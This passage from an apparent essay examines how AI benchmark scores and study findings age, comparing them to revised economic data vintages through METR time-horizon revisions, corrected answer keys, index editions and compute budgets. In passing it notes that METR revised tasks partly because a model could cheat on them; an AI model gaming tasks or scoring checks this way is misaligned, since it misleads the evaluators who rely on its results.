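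√(0.5 × 0.5 / 92) ≈ 0.052,

or 5.2 percentage points, so about 95% of guessing models would score between 40% and 60%. Fable 5 is at the edge of that range. The best of many scores is also likely to contain some luck. If 20 models all guessed independently, there would be a slightly better than even chance that at least one of them reached 60%. Fable 5 may never have been much better than the models that followed it.

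Still, results from the newer models gave no reason to change the conclusion that AI judges these proposals less well than experts do. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap, and Fable 5 already scored 69% on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different research questions.

*TasteVal* (Sherburn 2026), a test with a similar name and subject, gave the opposite result. It tested 20 models released between 2023 and 2026 on eight research problems. The model designs experiments and decides what to try next, while a separate AI program, kept the same throughout, carries them out. *TasteVal* measures how much computing the experiments need to reach a given score, so a model that matches a human expert with half the computing gets a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 got 2.3 (confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) against the best attempt by a human expert on each problem.

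TasteVal and TASTE measure different skills. In TasteVal, an experiment either improves the score or doesn't, while in TASTE the right answer is whatever experienced researchers preferred. A headline saying that AI has or lacks "research taste" could be based on either test.

TasteVal also shows how hard it is to say how quickly results go out of date. Since December 2025, the multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before. But the final scores in the same tests doubled every 14.6 months throughout. A result from early 2026 therefore looks very old by the multiplier but fairly recent by the final scores.

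### Which conclusions last?

Iacono suggests asking how quickly each claim in a paper is likely to go out of date, instead of how old the paper is. He distinguishes four types of claim. Some of the examples here are his.

| Type of claim | Example | How it is likely to age |
|---|---|---|
| Current capability or ranking | AI cannot pass this exam | Fast, after a major new model or a change in the set-up |
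| Behaviour of a product | How often a chatbot refuses to answer | Fast, when the company changes the product or its rules |
| Error patterns and their causes | Which kinds of question a model gets wrong | Varies, since a pattern may persist while the score changes |
| Effects on people and institutions | Whether students trust a chatbot | Often slowly, though the model still matters |

The blog post *Comparing performance of LLMs is not very interesting* discusses a randomised medical study in which members of the public acted out health problems and asked a chatbot for help. Participants identified a relevant condition 42–54% of the time with GPT-4o and 34–40% of the time with Command R+, a model from Cohere. A control group without these chatbots, who could use other resources such as Google, did so 55–67% of the time.

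The ranking of GPT-4o above Command R+ is of little use now that both have successors. The finding that all the chatbots did worse than the control group matters more, but a new model could overturn it. According to the blog post, the most lasting result is that all the models did much better when the researchers gave them the written scenario directly than when a person had to describe it. The models had enough medical knowledge, but something went wrong in the conversation, and more medical knowledge would not necessarily fix that.

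The post also warns against the reverse mistake of claiming, without an experiment, that GPT-5.4 does better than GPT-4o in this study, although it might.

METR's two experiments are a difficult case for Iacono's classification. He expects findings about people and their work, such as how AI affects a programmer's working day, to age most slowly. Yet the 2025 result may have gone out of date in about a year, as may any earlier finding about programmers' willingness to work without AI. Iacono allows for this by advising authors to consider whether an effect on people depends on what the model can do, as it clearly did in the METR trial. The programmers' misjudgement of their own speed may last longer, because it seems to depend less on the quality of the tools.

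The four types are a proposal, and Iacono acknowledges that nobody has validated them. It isn't yet known whether two reviewers would sort the same claims the same way.

### Titles that carry a date

METR put the date of the AI it studied in the title of its paper, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Hong and colleagues (not the Hong at Epoch AI) did the same with *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a trial with 153 beginners in a real laboratory. They found no significant difference in how many people completed a core set of tasks with and without LLM assistance. The paper appeared in February 2026, so without "Mid-2025" in the title, many readers would have assumed it was about that winter's models.

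People can easily drop the date when they repeat a result, even if it is in the paper's title. METR's own summary, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, begins with "early-2025 AI tools" but ends with "AI makes them slower", which is easier to remember and has no date.

*An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*, a post on the technology blog Birchtree, described the result as programmers being 20% slower with "AI tools". It dropped the early-2025 label but mentioned that the study was from the previous year. The writer had only just come across METR's February update and remarked on the delay. *METR's developer productivity research* gave the year of the study but not the date of the tools, which in this case was the same.

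These few blog posts all come from people who read METR's update, so they can't show how often a dated title prevents misunderstanding. But they suggest that a label works best when it also appears in the sentence people are most likely to quote.

### Pooling results from several generations

Reviews often combine many studies into one estimate, which is usually more reliable because errors in individual studies partly cancel out. This works less well if the studies tested different generations of models, because the average then depends on how many studies covered each generation.

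In the Metaculus results, the professionals' average lead fell from 14.5 points in the first four seasons to 0.8 in the last two. The average across all six seasons is 9.9 points, which is too low for 2024 and 2025 and much too high for 2026.

Giving more weight to the more precise results, as reviewers often do, doesn't solve this. The usual weight is 1 divided by the square of the standard error. The confidence interval for spring 2026 was less than half as wide as the one for April–June 2025, so the later season would get about 5.7 times the weight. The pooled lead for these two seasons is

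(1 × 20.03 + 5.7 × 1.25) / 6.7 ≈ 4.1 points.

The actual leads were 20 points and 1.25 points, so the estimate of 4.1 matches neither season's lead. If the earlier result had been the more precise of the two, the estimate would have been closer to 20.

Sorting studies by publication year helps only a little, since a journal article from 2026 may report on an older model than a preprint from 2025 does. Iacono recommends that reviewers record the age of the model and the type of claim for each study. They could then report results for each model generation separately, or check whether the result changes with the model's release date.

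Pooling results from several generations of models can help show what the models have in common. If models from 2024, 2025 and 2026 all make the same kind of mistake, it is less likely to be a quirk of one model. *Comparing performance of LLMs is not very interesting* makes this argument for testing several models even when all of them will soon be obsolete.

### Which studies get repeated?

The studies researchers repeat are not a random sample, so we can't use them to estimate how many published conclusions would change. Automated benchmarks cost little to run on a new model, and companies run them for every release. Companies can also choose which results to announce. The comparisons Iacono lists come from such announcements, and all show improvement.

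Trials with people are slow and expensive, and METR's experience suggests that control groups are becoming harder to find. The findings Iacono expects to last longest are therefore probably the ones researchers check least often.

Studies with surprising results are also more likely to be repeated. METR's first trial contradicted the expectations of its own participants and of the economists who had predicted that AI would shorten the tasks by 39%. But a surprising result is more likely than an ordinary one to be partly due to chance, so a repeat will probably give a less extreme result. If ten teams test the same model and only the team with the lowest score repeats its test, the second score will probably be higher even if nobody has changed the model.

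Testing the old model again alongside the new one guards against this, as long as the old one is still available. Sherburn's approach of testing models from several years on the same tasks offers much the same protection. Iacono proposes a smaller check for studies whose conclusions are both important and likely to change. Before a new model comes out, the researchers choose a small set of cases that could alter the conclusion, such as the hardest questions and those near the pass mark, and later run only these on the new model. It is not yet known whether such a small test would predict the result of a full rerun.

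## Does a model's release date play the same part as a data vintage?

A model's release date mostly plays a different part. A vintage is the date at which something was known about a quarter, while a release date helps to identify which model the researchers tested. In the notation x(t, v), the release date is closer to the reference period t than to the vintage v.

A statistical office might first estimate growth in the first quarter of 2024 at 1.4% and later revise it to 2.3%. Both figures describe the same three months, so the second replaces the first. GPT-5's score of 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified did not replace GPT-4o's 33.2%, because the scores describe different models, like growth rates for two different quarters. Anyone who reran the same build of GPT-4o in the same way should still get about 33.2%.

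Leaving out the model is therefore like saying that the economy grew 2.3% without naming the quarter, which is a more basic omission than leaving out the vintage. Croushore and Stark included interest rates in their archive of old data even though nobody revises them. The rate for a given month is the same in every vintage, but a reader still needs to know the month. Similarly, a snapshot's score on an unchanged answer key is the same in every vintage, but a reader still needs to know which snapshot it belongs to.

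Models don't match quarters perfectly, because quarters follow each other one at a time, whereas a company can release several models on the same day. Strictly, the model corresponds to the quarter t, and its release date only shows where it belongs in the sequence.

### What later work can change about a score

A model's score can still change after its release. The benchmark's maintainers may correct the answer key, or other researchers may find a way to get more out of the same model. To keep these apart, let

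s(m, c, v)

be the score of model m in configuration c under scoring version v. Here m plays the part of the reference period, and v does the same job as in x(t, v), because a new answer key changes the number without changing the model or its answers.

The configuration's part is harder to determine because it depends on the claim. If the claim is that a model scored 68% without web search, the configuration is part of what the researchers measured, and a later test with web search measures something else. But if the claim is about what the model can do, each configuration gives only an estimate, and later attempts can improve on it. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) calls such attempts capability elicitation. They include improving the prompt, giving the model access to tools, and generating several answers and choosing the best.

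AISI's *More compute, more capability* shows how much a result can depend on one setting, the number of tokens (short pieces of text) a model can process before it has to stop. The institute estimated models' time horizons on a set of cybersecurity tasks under different token limits. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it has an 80% chance of completing. One recent model's horizon was about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 4 hours with 50 million. For the current frontier, the estimates were roughly 2 hours and 14 hours.

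The improvement from the recent model to the frontier is 3-fold or 3.5-fold when both have the same budget, but 21-fold when the recent model has the small budget and the frontier has the large one.

If a score is still rising when the budget runs out, AISI treats it as a lower bound on what the model can do. The best score known by date d is then

B(m, d) = the highest s(m, c, v) among all configurations c that anyone has tried by d.

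As long as the answer key stays the same, B can only rise or stay put. Revisions to US GDP growth go both ways and roughly cancel out, so B does not behave like GDP. (It also has a weakness of its own, because the best of many attempts usually owes something to luck.)

Several modest restrictions could add up to a large one. Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate this with nine settings that each leave a model with 95% of its ability. If the effects multiply, the test captures only 0.95⁹, or 63%, of that ability. They caution that real settings interact and can make up for one another. Readers often can't tell which configuration produced a score. In the same audit, only 21.2% of full-text articles on reasoning models disclosed whether the researchers had turned reasoning on.

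### A false gain from a corrected answer key

Suppose a hypothetical exam has 200 questions. Its first answer key, v₁, is wrong on 20, and its second, v₂, corrects those errors. Researchers tested model A when only v₁ existed, and 120 of its answers matched the key, or 60%. A year later, another team tested model B against v₂, and 148 answers matched, or 74%. Neither model could search the web. A reader who compares the two papers sees a gain of 14 points.

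To find the real gain, one has to mark model A's old answers again. On the 20 faulty questions, A had given the right answer 15 times and the key's wrong answer once. With v₂ it gains 15 marks and loses one, which makes 134, or 67%. The apparent gain then has two parts:

s(B, c, v₂) − s(A, c, v₁) = [s(B, c, v₂) − s(A, c, v₂)] + [s(A, c, v₂) − s(A, c, v₁)]

14 = 7 + 7.

Half the gain comes from the new answer key. Comparing scores graded with different keys is the same mistake as comparing investment growth from a 1991 data set with that from a 1999 one.

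Model B answered 18 of the 20 faulty questions correctly and never gave the wrong answer listed in the key, so it would have scored 130, or 65%, on v₁. The second team also ran Model B with web search.

| | Old key (v₁) | Corrected key (v₂) |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, no web search | 60% | 67% |
| Model B, no web search | 65% | 74% |
| Model B, web search | – | 80% |

Using the old key for both models avoids the false gain but understates the real gain, showing 5 points instead of 7. The better model loses more marks to the faulty key because it correctly answers more of the questions that the key has wrong, and even a perfect model would score only 90% on v₁.

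If the second team had reported only the result with web search, the apparent gain would have been 20 points, of which 6 came from the search, 7 from the model and 7 from the key.

Release dates would not have exposed the error, because a reader who knew them would still have seen 60% and 74% and found a gain of 14 points. To catch it, the reader needs the scoring version, or at least a test date that shows which key the researchers could have used. This example does not show how often maintainers correct real benchmarks, or by how much.

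### What if the question is what AI can do now?

One could reply that few readers care about model A, and that most want to know what AI can do today. For that purpose, an old score is an outdated estimate of a quantity that keeps changing. Gringras and Salahshoor define their subject in much this way, as the difference between the systems a paper tested and the systems a reasonable reader today would think it describes.

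The quantities that official statistics measure also change over time. The US unemployment rate for November 2026 was 4.0%, according to Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*. If someone finds that number in December 2027 and takes it for the current rate, the mistake has almost nothing to do with vintages. *Frontiers of Real-Time Data Analysis* explains that the rate comes from a household survey whose responses don't change after the interviews. Only the seasonal factors change, so revisions are small, and a newer vintage would still put November 2026 at about 4.0%. The reader's mistake is applying that month's rate to a later month. People who repeat a 2024 exam score as a fact about today's AI make the same mistake.

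Readers of news reports are less likely to make this mistake with unemployment than with AI. Rainey's headline and Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) both name the month. Neither names the year, but both articles appeared on 4 December, four days after the month ended, so readers can work out the period almost entirely from the article's date. The date of an AI study is a much weaker guide, since the model may have been more than a year old when the study appeared.

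There is a better version of the reply, though. Let F(t, d) be the best score of any model publicly available at date t, as far as anyone could tell from tests published by date d. Suppose that model B came out in January 2026 but that its score appeared only in November. What could AI do in June 2026? Using the corrected key and no web search, the studies published by June suggest 67%, which is model A's score. The studies published by December suggest 74%:

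F(June 2026, December 2026) − F(June 2026, June 2026) = 74 − 67 = 7.

Economists would call this a revision, because the same reference period is estimated from what was known at two different dates. BEA's advance estimates of GDP, which also have to fill gaps in the data, are similar.

So if the claim is about the frontier, the economists' warning does apply. But BEA knowingly extrapolates from recent trends, while readers who take an old score as current probably extrapolate without noticing and assume no progress at all. Unless the answer key is corrected, a later test of another model can show that their estimate was too low, but not that it was too high. An economist would call such a revision predictable in direction but not in size, since a newer model might score no better on this exam.

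The term "AI" in such a claim is also ambiguous. The unemployment rate has a fixed official definition, but "what AI can do" could mean what the best model can do with a huge budget or what the free chatbot most people use can do. F has no value until someone chooses a definition.

The reply therefore works for "AI scores 60%" but not for "model A scored 60%", which stays true however many models come out. In both cases, the reader needs to know which model was tested and when it was current.

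### Machines built in different years

Economists also use "vintage" in a sense that suits AI models better. In vintage capital theory, a machine's vintage is the year it was built.

Greenwood and Jovanovic (2001), in *Accounting for Growth*, explain where the idea came from. In Robert Solow's growth models of 1956 and 1957, better technology made all equipment more productive, including equipment that firms already owned. Solow himself found this odd. In 1960 he called it a "striking assumption" that "old and new capital equipment participate equally in technical progress", and he built a model in which progress arrives only in new machines. The effective stock of capital is then

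k(t) = ∫₀^∞ e^(−δs) q(t − s) i(t − s) ds.

In this formula, i(t − s) is what firms invested s years ago, q(t − s) is how good the technology was then, and e^(−δs) is the share of those machines that has not worn out. A machine keeps the q of the year it was bought. Greenwood and Jovanovic estimate from the falling price of equipment relative to consumer goods that q rose by about 4% a year in the United States after the Second World War. At that rate, the same investment buys 48% more effective capital ten years later.

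A snapshot is like one of these machines, except that it doesn't wear out, so δ is zero. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) apply the theory this way in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*. They follow model versions sold through OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers can switch between companies' models by changing a line of text. Since a version's weights stay the same, they attribute any fall in its value to newer competitors.

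The median frontier version lost half its share of the marketplace's revenue in twelve weeks and about 96% in a year. Other companies' newer versions took about four fifths of what it lost. The half-life of a version's share was nine weeks in programming and seven months in role-play, while versions used for translation showed no decline.

These numbers measure how quickly buyers switch to other models, not how quickly research goes out of date. They also come from customers who can switch unusually easily. A version's market share can collapse even when its sales fall only slightly. The marketplace grew about twelvefold over a typical version's first year, so the median frontier version still on sale after that year earned only 8% less than before.

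Developers typically stopped serving a version after sixteen months. In Gabashvili's audit, the newest model in the median publication was 15.6 months old when the publication appeared. These figures come from different samples, but many readers may first see a study around the time they can no longer run the model it tested.

The idea of vintage capital captures the main point, that an old model stays as it was while newer ones overtake it. A reader who thinks of a score as a measurement of a 2024 machine will not mistake it for a measurement of all machines. But the theory is about how much an economy can produce with equipment of various ages, so it doesn't cover how to report a number. It also doesn't account for the answer key. Zhang and colleagues ran into that problem because the testing firm whose capability index they wanted to use rescales it whenever it revises its benchmarks.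 They estimated a common scale for all the versions instead.

An old model's performance can also change after its release, much as an old machine's can when it is refitted. The adapter made for OpenAI's models sharply raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 without changing the model's weights.

### Where the comparison with official statistics fails

A Bank of England paper, *Estimating time variation in measurement error from data revisions*, notes that statistical offices refine their figures over time, so recent periods are usually less well measured than older ones. But nobody is responsible for refining an old AI model's benchmark scores. Once a successor is out, researchers have little reason to test the old model again, and they may not be able to after the developer withdraws it.

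Like AI scores, GDP doesn't really have a final value, as the long history of the figure for early 1977 shows. Many statistical models assume that the true value becomes known after a few revisions, but Jacobs and van Norden (2011), in *Modeling data revisions*, show how to do without that assumption.

The average score of a snapshot in a fixed configuration with a fixed answer key may even be easier to measure than GDP, because anyone with access can estimate it as closely as they like by repeating the test. A model's best score can be harder to establish. On TerminalBench, a set of programming tasks, AISI found that scores kept rising even at ten times the budget that public evaluations usually report, though on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model it tested levelled off within its usual budget. No amount of testing will settle what AI can do "now", because the next release can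 change the answer.

A table of GDP vintages has one number in each cell because one agency publishes the official figure. A developer, a university and a testing firm can all publish different scores for the same model in the same month. None of these scores replaces the others, so most benchmark scores would never get an end date in an archive such as ALFRED. One could add a fourth index to s(m, c, v) for whoever ran the test, though a full description of the configuration should make that index mostly unnecessary.

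The publisher may also have a stake in the result. Governments like high growth figures, but the statisticians who compile them aren't selling a product. AI companies sell the models whose scores they announce, and they choose the reasoning effort, tools and number of attempts, as well as which benchmarks to mention. According to *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026), most scores for frontier models come from the companies' own reports and blog posts.

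This does not necessarily make a company's score less informative. The people who built a model may well come closest to measuring what it can do at its best, while an academic team with a small budget gets a score that is too low. The errors in company and academic scores have different causes, so there is no reason to expect them to cancel out in an average.

Independent checks would help, but according to *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, they appear weeks to months after a release. A check of GPT-6 Astra that took two months would have appeared only about two weeks before the model's successor.

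## Are benchmark scores themselves revised?

Benchmark scores do change after publication, sometimes by a lot. In January 2026, METR raised its time horizon estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5 from 138 minutes to 214. METR's time horizon is like AISI's, but for a 50% chance of success instead of 80%. In the notation s(m, c, v), the model m stayed the same, but METR had changed its tasks and its testing software.

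### Corrected answer keys

Wrong answer keys are common enough to matter. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 study of MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge. The study found errors in 6.49% of all the questions, and in 57% of the virology questions it analysed.

On a small benchmark, a few corrections to the answer key can noticeably change a model's score. Suppose graders mark 45 of a model's 50 answers right, then check the other five and find that the model was right and the key was wrong on four of them. Correcting the key raises the model's score from 90% to 98%.

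When graders correct an answer key because a strong model's answers differ from it, the corrections favour that model. Graders have a reason to recheck the key when the answers differ, but not when a model gives the same wrong answer as the key.

Testers often correct a benchmark and change its contents at the same time. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very hard academic questions made by Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, had 3,000 questions in the paper that introduced it, *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025). An early Scale Labs leaderboard, *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)*, has 2,700, and the current one has 2,500. The makers had removed questions that AI models with web search could answer, and replaced some of them from a backup pool. The version published in *Nature* as *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) also has 2,500 questions.

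The same two organisations have since produced HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, reported that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on it and GPT-6 Astra scored 64%. Its announcement doesn't give these models' scores on the original exam, so it doesn't show how the refinement affected their scores.

The mix of questions affects the gap between the two models' scores. Half of HLE-Diamond tests reasoning, where both models score 78%. The other half tests knowledge, where Opus 5.5 scores 58% and Astra 50%. If four fifths of the questions tested reasoning, the same success rates would give Opus 5.5 an overall score of 74% and Astra 72.4%, reducing the gap from 4 points to 1.6.

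Artificial Analysis reports how scores changed when it revised AA-Omniscience, its test of knowledge and hallucination. It removed questions that were public or had become too easy, added new ones and rewrote faulty ones. Scores fell by 2 points on average but by only 0.6 at the median, so a few models must have lost much more than the rest. Because the firm made all these changes together, we can't tell how much of the drop came from correcting errors.

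### METR's new tasks

The best-documented revision is METR's. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228 by adding 73 and removing 15. METR also changed the definition or the estimated human time of 53 others, often because a description was confusing, the scoring had errors or a model could cheat. For seven models, the announcement lists both horizons, in minutes:

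| Model | Old tasks | New tasks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 snapshot) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 snapshot) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Comparing the November GPT-4 in the first column with GPT-5 in the second gives a 25-fold increase in the horizon. The increase was 16-fold on the old tasks and 59-fold on the new ones. METR's estimate of how long the frontier horizon takes to double, using models since 2023, fell from 165 days to 131.

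These numbers are less exact than they look. The new estimate for GPT-5 falls well within METR's 95% interval from the old tasks, which ran from 68 to 281 minutes. Of the seven new estimates, only the November GPT-4's falls outside its old interval.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) may help explain why GPT-4's figures fell so far. Fithian recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that a task gets steadily harder for AI as it takes people longer. He found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take people about 2 minutes and tasks that take them about 30. Both GPT-4 snapshots have horizons in that range, where a small change in how many tasks a model solves can move its horizon by many minutes.

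METR re-estimated only 14 of 33 models, partly because others were no longer available or needed different software. Its long-run trend combines the new estimates with the old ones for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which the chart shows in a different colour. In the combined series, the time horizon doubles every 196 days, the same as before the update. But if the new tasks would also have lowered the oldest models' horizons, as they did GPT-4's, a trend measured entirely on the new tasks would be steeper.

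### A mistake in the calculation

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected an error that involved neither the tasks nor the models' answers. It estimates a model's chance of completing a task that takes people time t as

1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where h is the 50% horizon and β says how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The fitting procedure contained a penalty on large values of β, which made the curves too flat.

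If a model completes 80% of two-hour tasks, the formula gives h = 2 × 4^(1/β), which is 8 hours if β is 1 but 11.3 hours if β is 0.8. METR (2026) explained in a post later that month that removing the penalty cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The change had less effect on the earlier models.

In the same post, METR also tried other reasonable calculations for Claude Opus 4.6, which had a corrected horizon of about 12 hours. Leaving out publicly available tasks reduced the horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes. Counting every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success reduced it to 9 hours, even though this is strictly better than what the model did. Occasional failures on easy tasks had flattened the curve, which made it cross 50% at a longer task length.

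Outsiders have found choices that move the horizon estimates in the opposite direction. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) accounted for people who had tried METR's tasks and failed, which raised the horizons by 28–47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, so the growth rate seems to depend more on which tasks METR includes than on how one analyses the results.

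A 20% correction is also small next to the uncertainty that METR already reports. Two days after the correction, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, gave an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. She wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that she did not take the 12-hour estimate literally. She still raised her forecast for the end of 2026 from 24 hours to over 100, partly because the model had solved 14 of 19 very long tasks at least some of the time, a count that does not depend on β.

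### New editions of an index

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average of several benchmarks, and the firm changes which ones it includes. According to the changelog on Artificial Analysis' *AI Model & API Providers Analysis*, the firm tested GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, then announced version 4.2 of the index on 4 September, version 4.3 on 7 September and version 5 on 27 October. Someone who looked up the model's index score on 3, 5 and 8 September and again in November could have found figures from four versions of the index.

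A new edition can also widen the gaps between scores. Claude Sonnet 5.5's scores at its lowest and highest effort settings were 20 points apart in version 4.3 and 29 points apart in version 5. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the gap doubled from 10 points to 20.

Dropping easy questions can produce this. Version 5 uses 40 of the 70 questions in the physics benchmark CritPt v2, leaving out 30 that seven leading models had solved on every attempt. On the remaining 40, GPT-6 Astra scores 72% and Claude Opus 5.5 scores 61%. If both also solved the other 30, they would score 84% and 78% on the full set. The difference between two such models is 1.75 times as large (70/40) on the shorter test.

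According to the same announcement, open-weights models, whose weights anyone can download, went from 3 points behind the best model overall to 12. The 12-point figure is for Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose developer had not yet released the weights. The best models that people could already download were 26 points behind. Part of the nine-point increase between September and October probably comes from the stretched scale and different tests, rather than from open-weights models falling further behind.

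The firm launched a separate Progress Index with version 5 to track models over time on one continuous scale. Chain weighting serves a similar purpose in the GDP accounts.

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* puts many benchmarks on a single scale from the start, but this does not make old values permanent. Epoch estimates all the capabilities together and then sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. If c is a model's capability before scaling, its index value is

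130 + 20 × (c − c of Claude 3.5 Sonnet) / (c of GPT-5 − c of Claude 3.5 Sonnet).

Suppose, with invented values, that the estimates are 0 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2 for GPT-5 and 3 for a newer model, which gives the newer model an index of 160. If additional benchmarks then raise the estimate for GPT-5 to 2.5, GPT-5 stays at 150 by definition, but the newer model drops to 154 without being retested.

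Such shifts can matter a great deal even if the ranking stays the same. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) used a similar quality scale to calculate how fast AI prices fall after adjusting for improvements in the models, and found a decline of 0.73 log points a year, or about 52%. Excluding benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data hardly changed the ranking of models (the agreement was 0.998), but it changed the distances between them, and the rate of price change moved by 0.49 log points a year.

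### Getting more out of the same model

When METR changed its tasks, it also moved from its own testing software, Vivaria, to AISI's Inspect. It tested some models both ways, so one can see what each change did to o3's horizon, in minutes:

| | Vivaria | Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Old tasks | 94 | 78 |
| New tasks | 116 | 119 |

The horizon rose from 94 to 119 minutes. Changing the tasks first adds 22 minutes, and then changing the software adds 3. Changing the software first subtracts 16 minutes, and then changing the tasks adds 41. Some of this is chance, but METR did find that o3 and GPT-4o scored significantly higher on the old tasks with Vivaria than with Inspect. GPT-4o's horizon on those tasks was 9.2 minutes with Vivaria and 6.0 with Inspect.

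A model's official figure can therefore fall because the new set-up suits it less well, even though the best result anyone has obtained from it is unchanged. METR had good reasons to use one widely adopted framework for every model, but its series does not record each model's best performance.

Effort settings can matter even more. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 35 on version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index at low effort and 58 at maximum effort, which costs ten times as much per task. Neither score replaces the other, and a later score looks like a revision only when a report omits the settings. The same is true of GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3, with and without the adapter.

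### When the right answer changes

Some answer keys were correct when written but have since gone out of date. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 2023 benchmark that lists China as the world's most populous country, although the correct answer is now India.

They took five benchmarks of factual knowledge and picked out the questions whose answers can change over time. They then used an automated search to look for the answers that were correct in July 2025. The table shows how often the answer key differed from the search results, and how often GPT-4o mini was marked wrong for giving the up-to-date answer. Both figures are percentages of the time-sensitive questions only.

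| Benchmark | Released | Key out of date (%) | GPT-4o mini up to date but marked wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2017 | 37.1 | 19.9 |
| BoolQ | 2019 | 63.8 | 17.1 |
| Natural Questions | 2019 | 24.2 | 24.1 |
| TruthfulQA | 2022 | 36.9 | 23.1 |
| SelfAware | 2023 | 28.3 | 22.1 |

Some of these figures are hard to believe, such as the one implying that nearly two thirds of BoolQ's answers reversed within six years. BoolQ's questions are yes-or-no, so even an answer key made by flipping coins would be wrong only about half the time. Errors in the search may have inflated the figure. People who checked a sample judged that about 10% of the retrieved answers did not match the evidence found.

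The Natural Questions row is odd too. A model can lose a mark this way only on the 24.2% of questions whose answer key is out of date. GPT-4o mini apparently gave the current answer to almost all of them, although its snapshot was a year old. But the researchers had also used GPT-4o mini to extract the "current" answers from the search results, so the agreement may partly come from using the same model for both tasks.

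Jiang and colleagues suggest that newer models suffer more because they know more recent facts. Their table gives this little support. Llama 3.2 came out two months after GPT-4o mini but lost at most about half as many marks on every benchmark. The basic problem is real, but the study is weak evidence of how large it is.

Updating the answer key would not fully solve the problem, because a model from 2022 that answers "China" would lose a mark for an answer that was correct when its developer trained it. The question needs a reference period, as in "Which country had the most people in 2020?" Its answer would then need to change only if someone found better population figures.

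### News, noise or a new definition?

METR's seven pairs of figures allow a rough test of whether its revision was news (information that arrived later) or noise (an error in the first estimate). Regressing the logarithm of new/old on the logarithm of the old horizon gives a slope of about +0.26, so if one model's old horizon was ten times another's, its ratio of new to old was about 1.8 times as high. Noise would give a negative slope and news a slope of zero, so neither explanation fits. Most likely, METR changed what it was measuring. It says the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

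Seven models are far too few to settle this, and the two GPT-4 snapshots produce nearly all of the slope. Without them the slope is 0.03, which is consistent with the revisions being news, but all five remaining revisions were upward, and news revisions should average about zero.

The March correction is closer to noise, because METR needed only the right formula to make it, not new evidence. Errors in an answer key also make the first figure wrong, but they don't fully fit the noise model. That model assumes the error is unrelated to the true value, whereas a faulty key can lower the scores of strong AI models more than those of weak ones.

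A proper test would need many models, each identified by snapshot and configuration, with scores under both versions and the date of each. If only the answer key has changed, testers can rescore the models' saved answers. If the tasks have changed, they must run the old models again, and METR's experience suggests that many will no longer be available. The missing models are mostly old or weak, so the remaining ones could misrepresent how scores change.

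### Where the old scores are

| Change | Are the old values available? | Does anyone mix versions? | How was it announced? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's new tasks | Yes, as a separate series with data | Yes, in the long-run trend, with a note | Post with both sets of figures |
| METR's correction | Yes, in a chart of old and new values | Not in that chart | Line in a dated log, then a detailed post |
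| Shorter versions of HLE | Yes, on the 2,700-question leaderboard | No, the leaderboards are separate | Explanation on the leaderboard page |
| Artificial Analysis index | For some models, in dated articles | Yes, when comparing gaps across editions | Article for each edition |

METR documents its revisions unusually well, but old figures still appear among new ones. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lets readers switch between the old and new series and download the data. After the May 2026 update, the page's FAQ still listed GPT-5's horizon as around 2 hours 17 minutes, which matches the old series rather than the January 2026 figure of 3 hours 34 minutes.

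Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* has a version history and describes the tests the firm has retired, including the original HLE. A reader can use these to find which definition applied on a given day. Measuring revisions would also require each model's score under each version.

Researchers who used the Epoch index have preserved some of its old values. Gringras and Salahshoor, whose audit uses a frozen data set, put Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 142.0 and Claude Opus 4.5 at 149.9, and anyone can compare those numbers with later ones.

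None of these sources gives every value a start date and an end date, as ALFRED does. Zhu's method could be used to build a similar record of old leaderboards after the fact. He recovered past prices of AI models from archived web pages, including prices that appeared only in a page's underlying code, and kept the address and capture time of each. However, a capture shows only that a score was online on a certain day, not when it first appeared. Croushore and Stark had much the same problem with printed journals.

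### Retiring a benchmark

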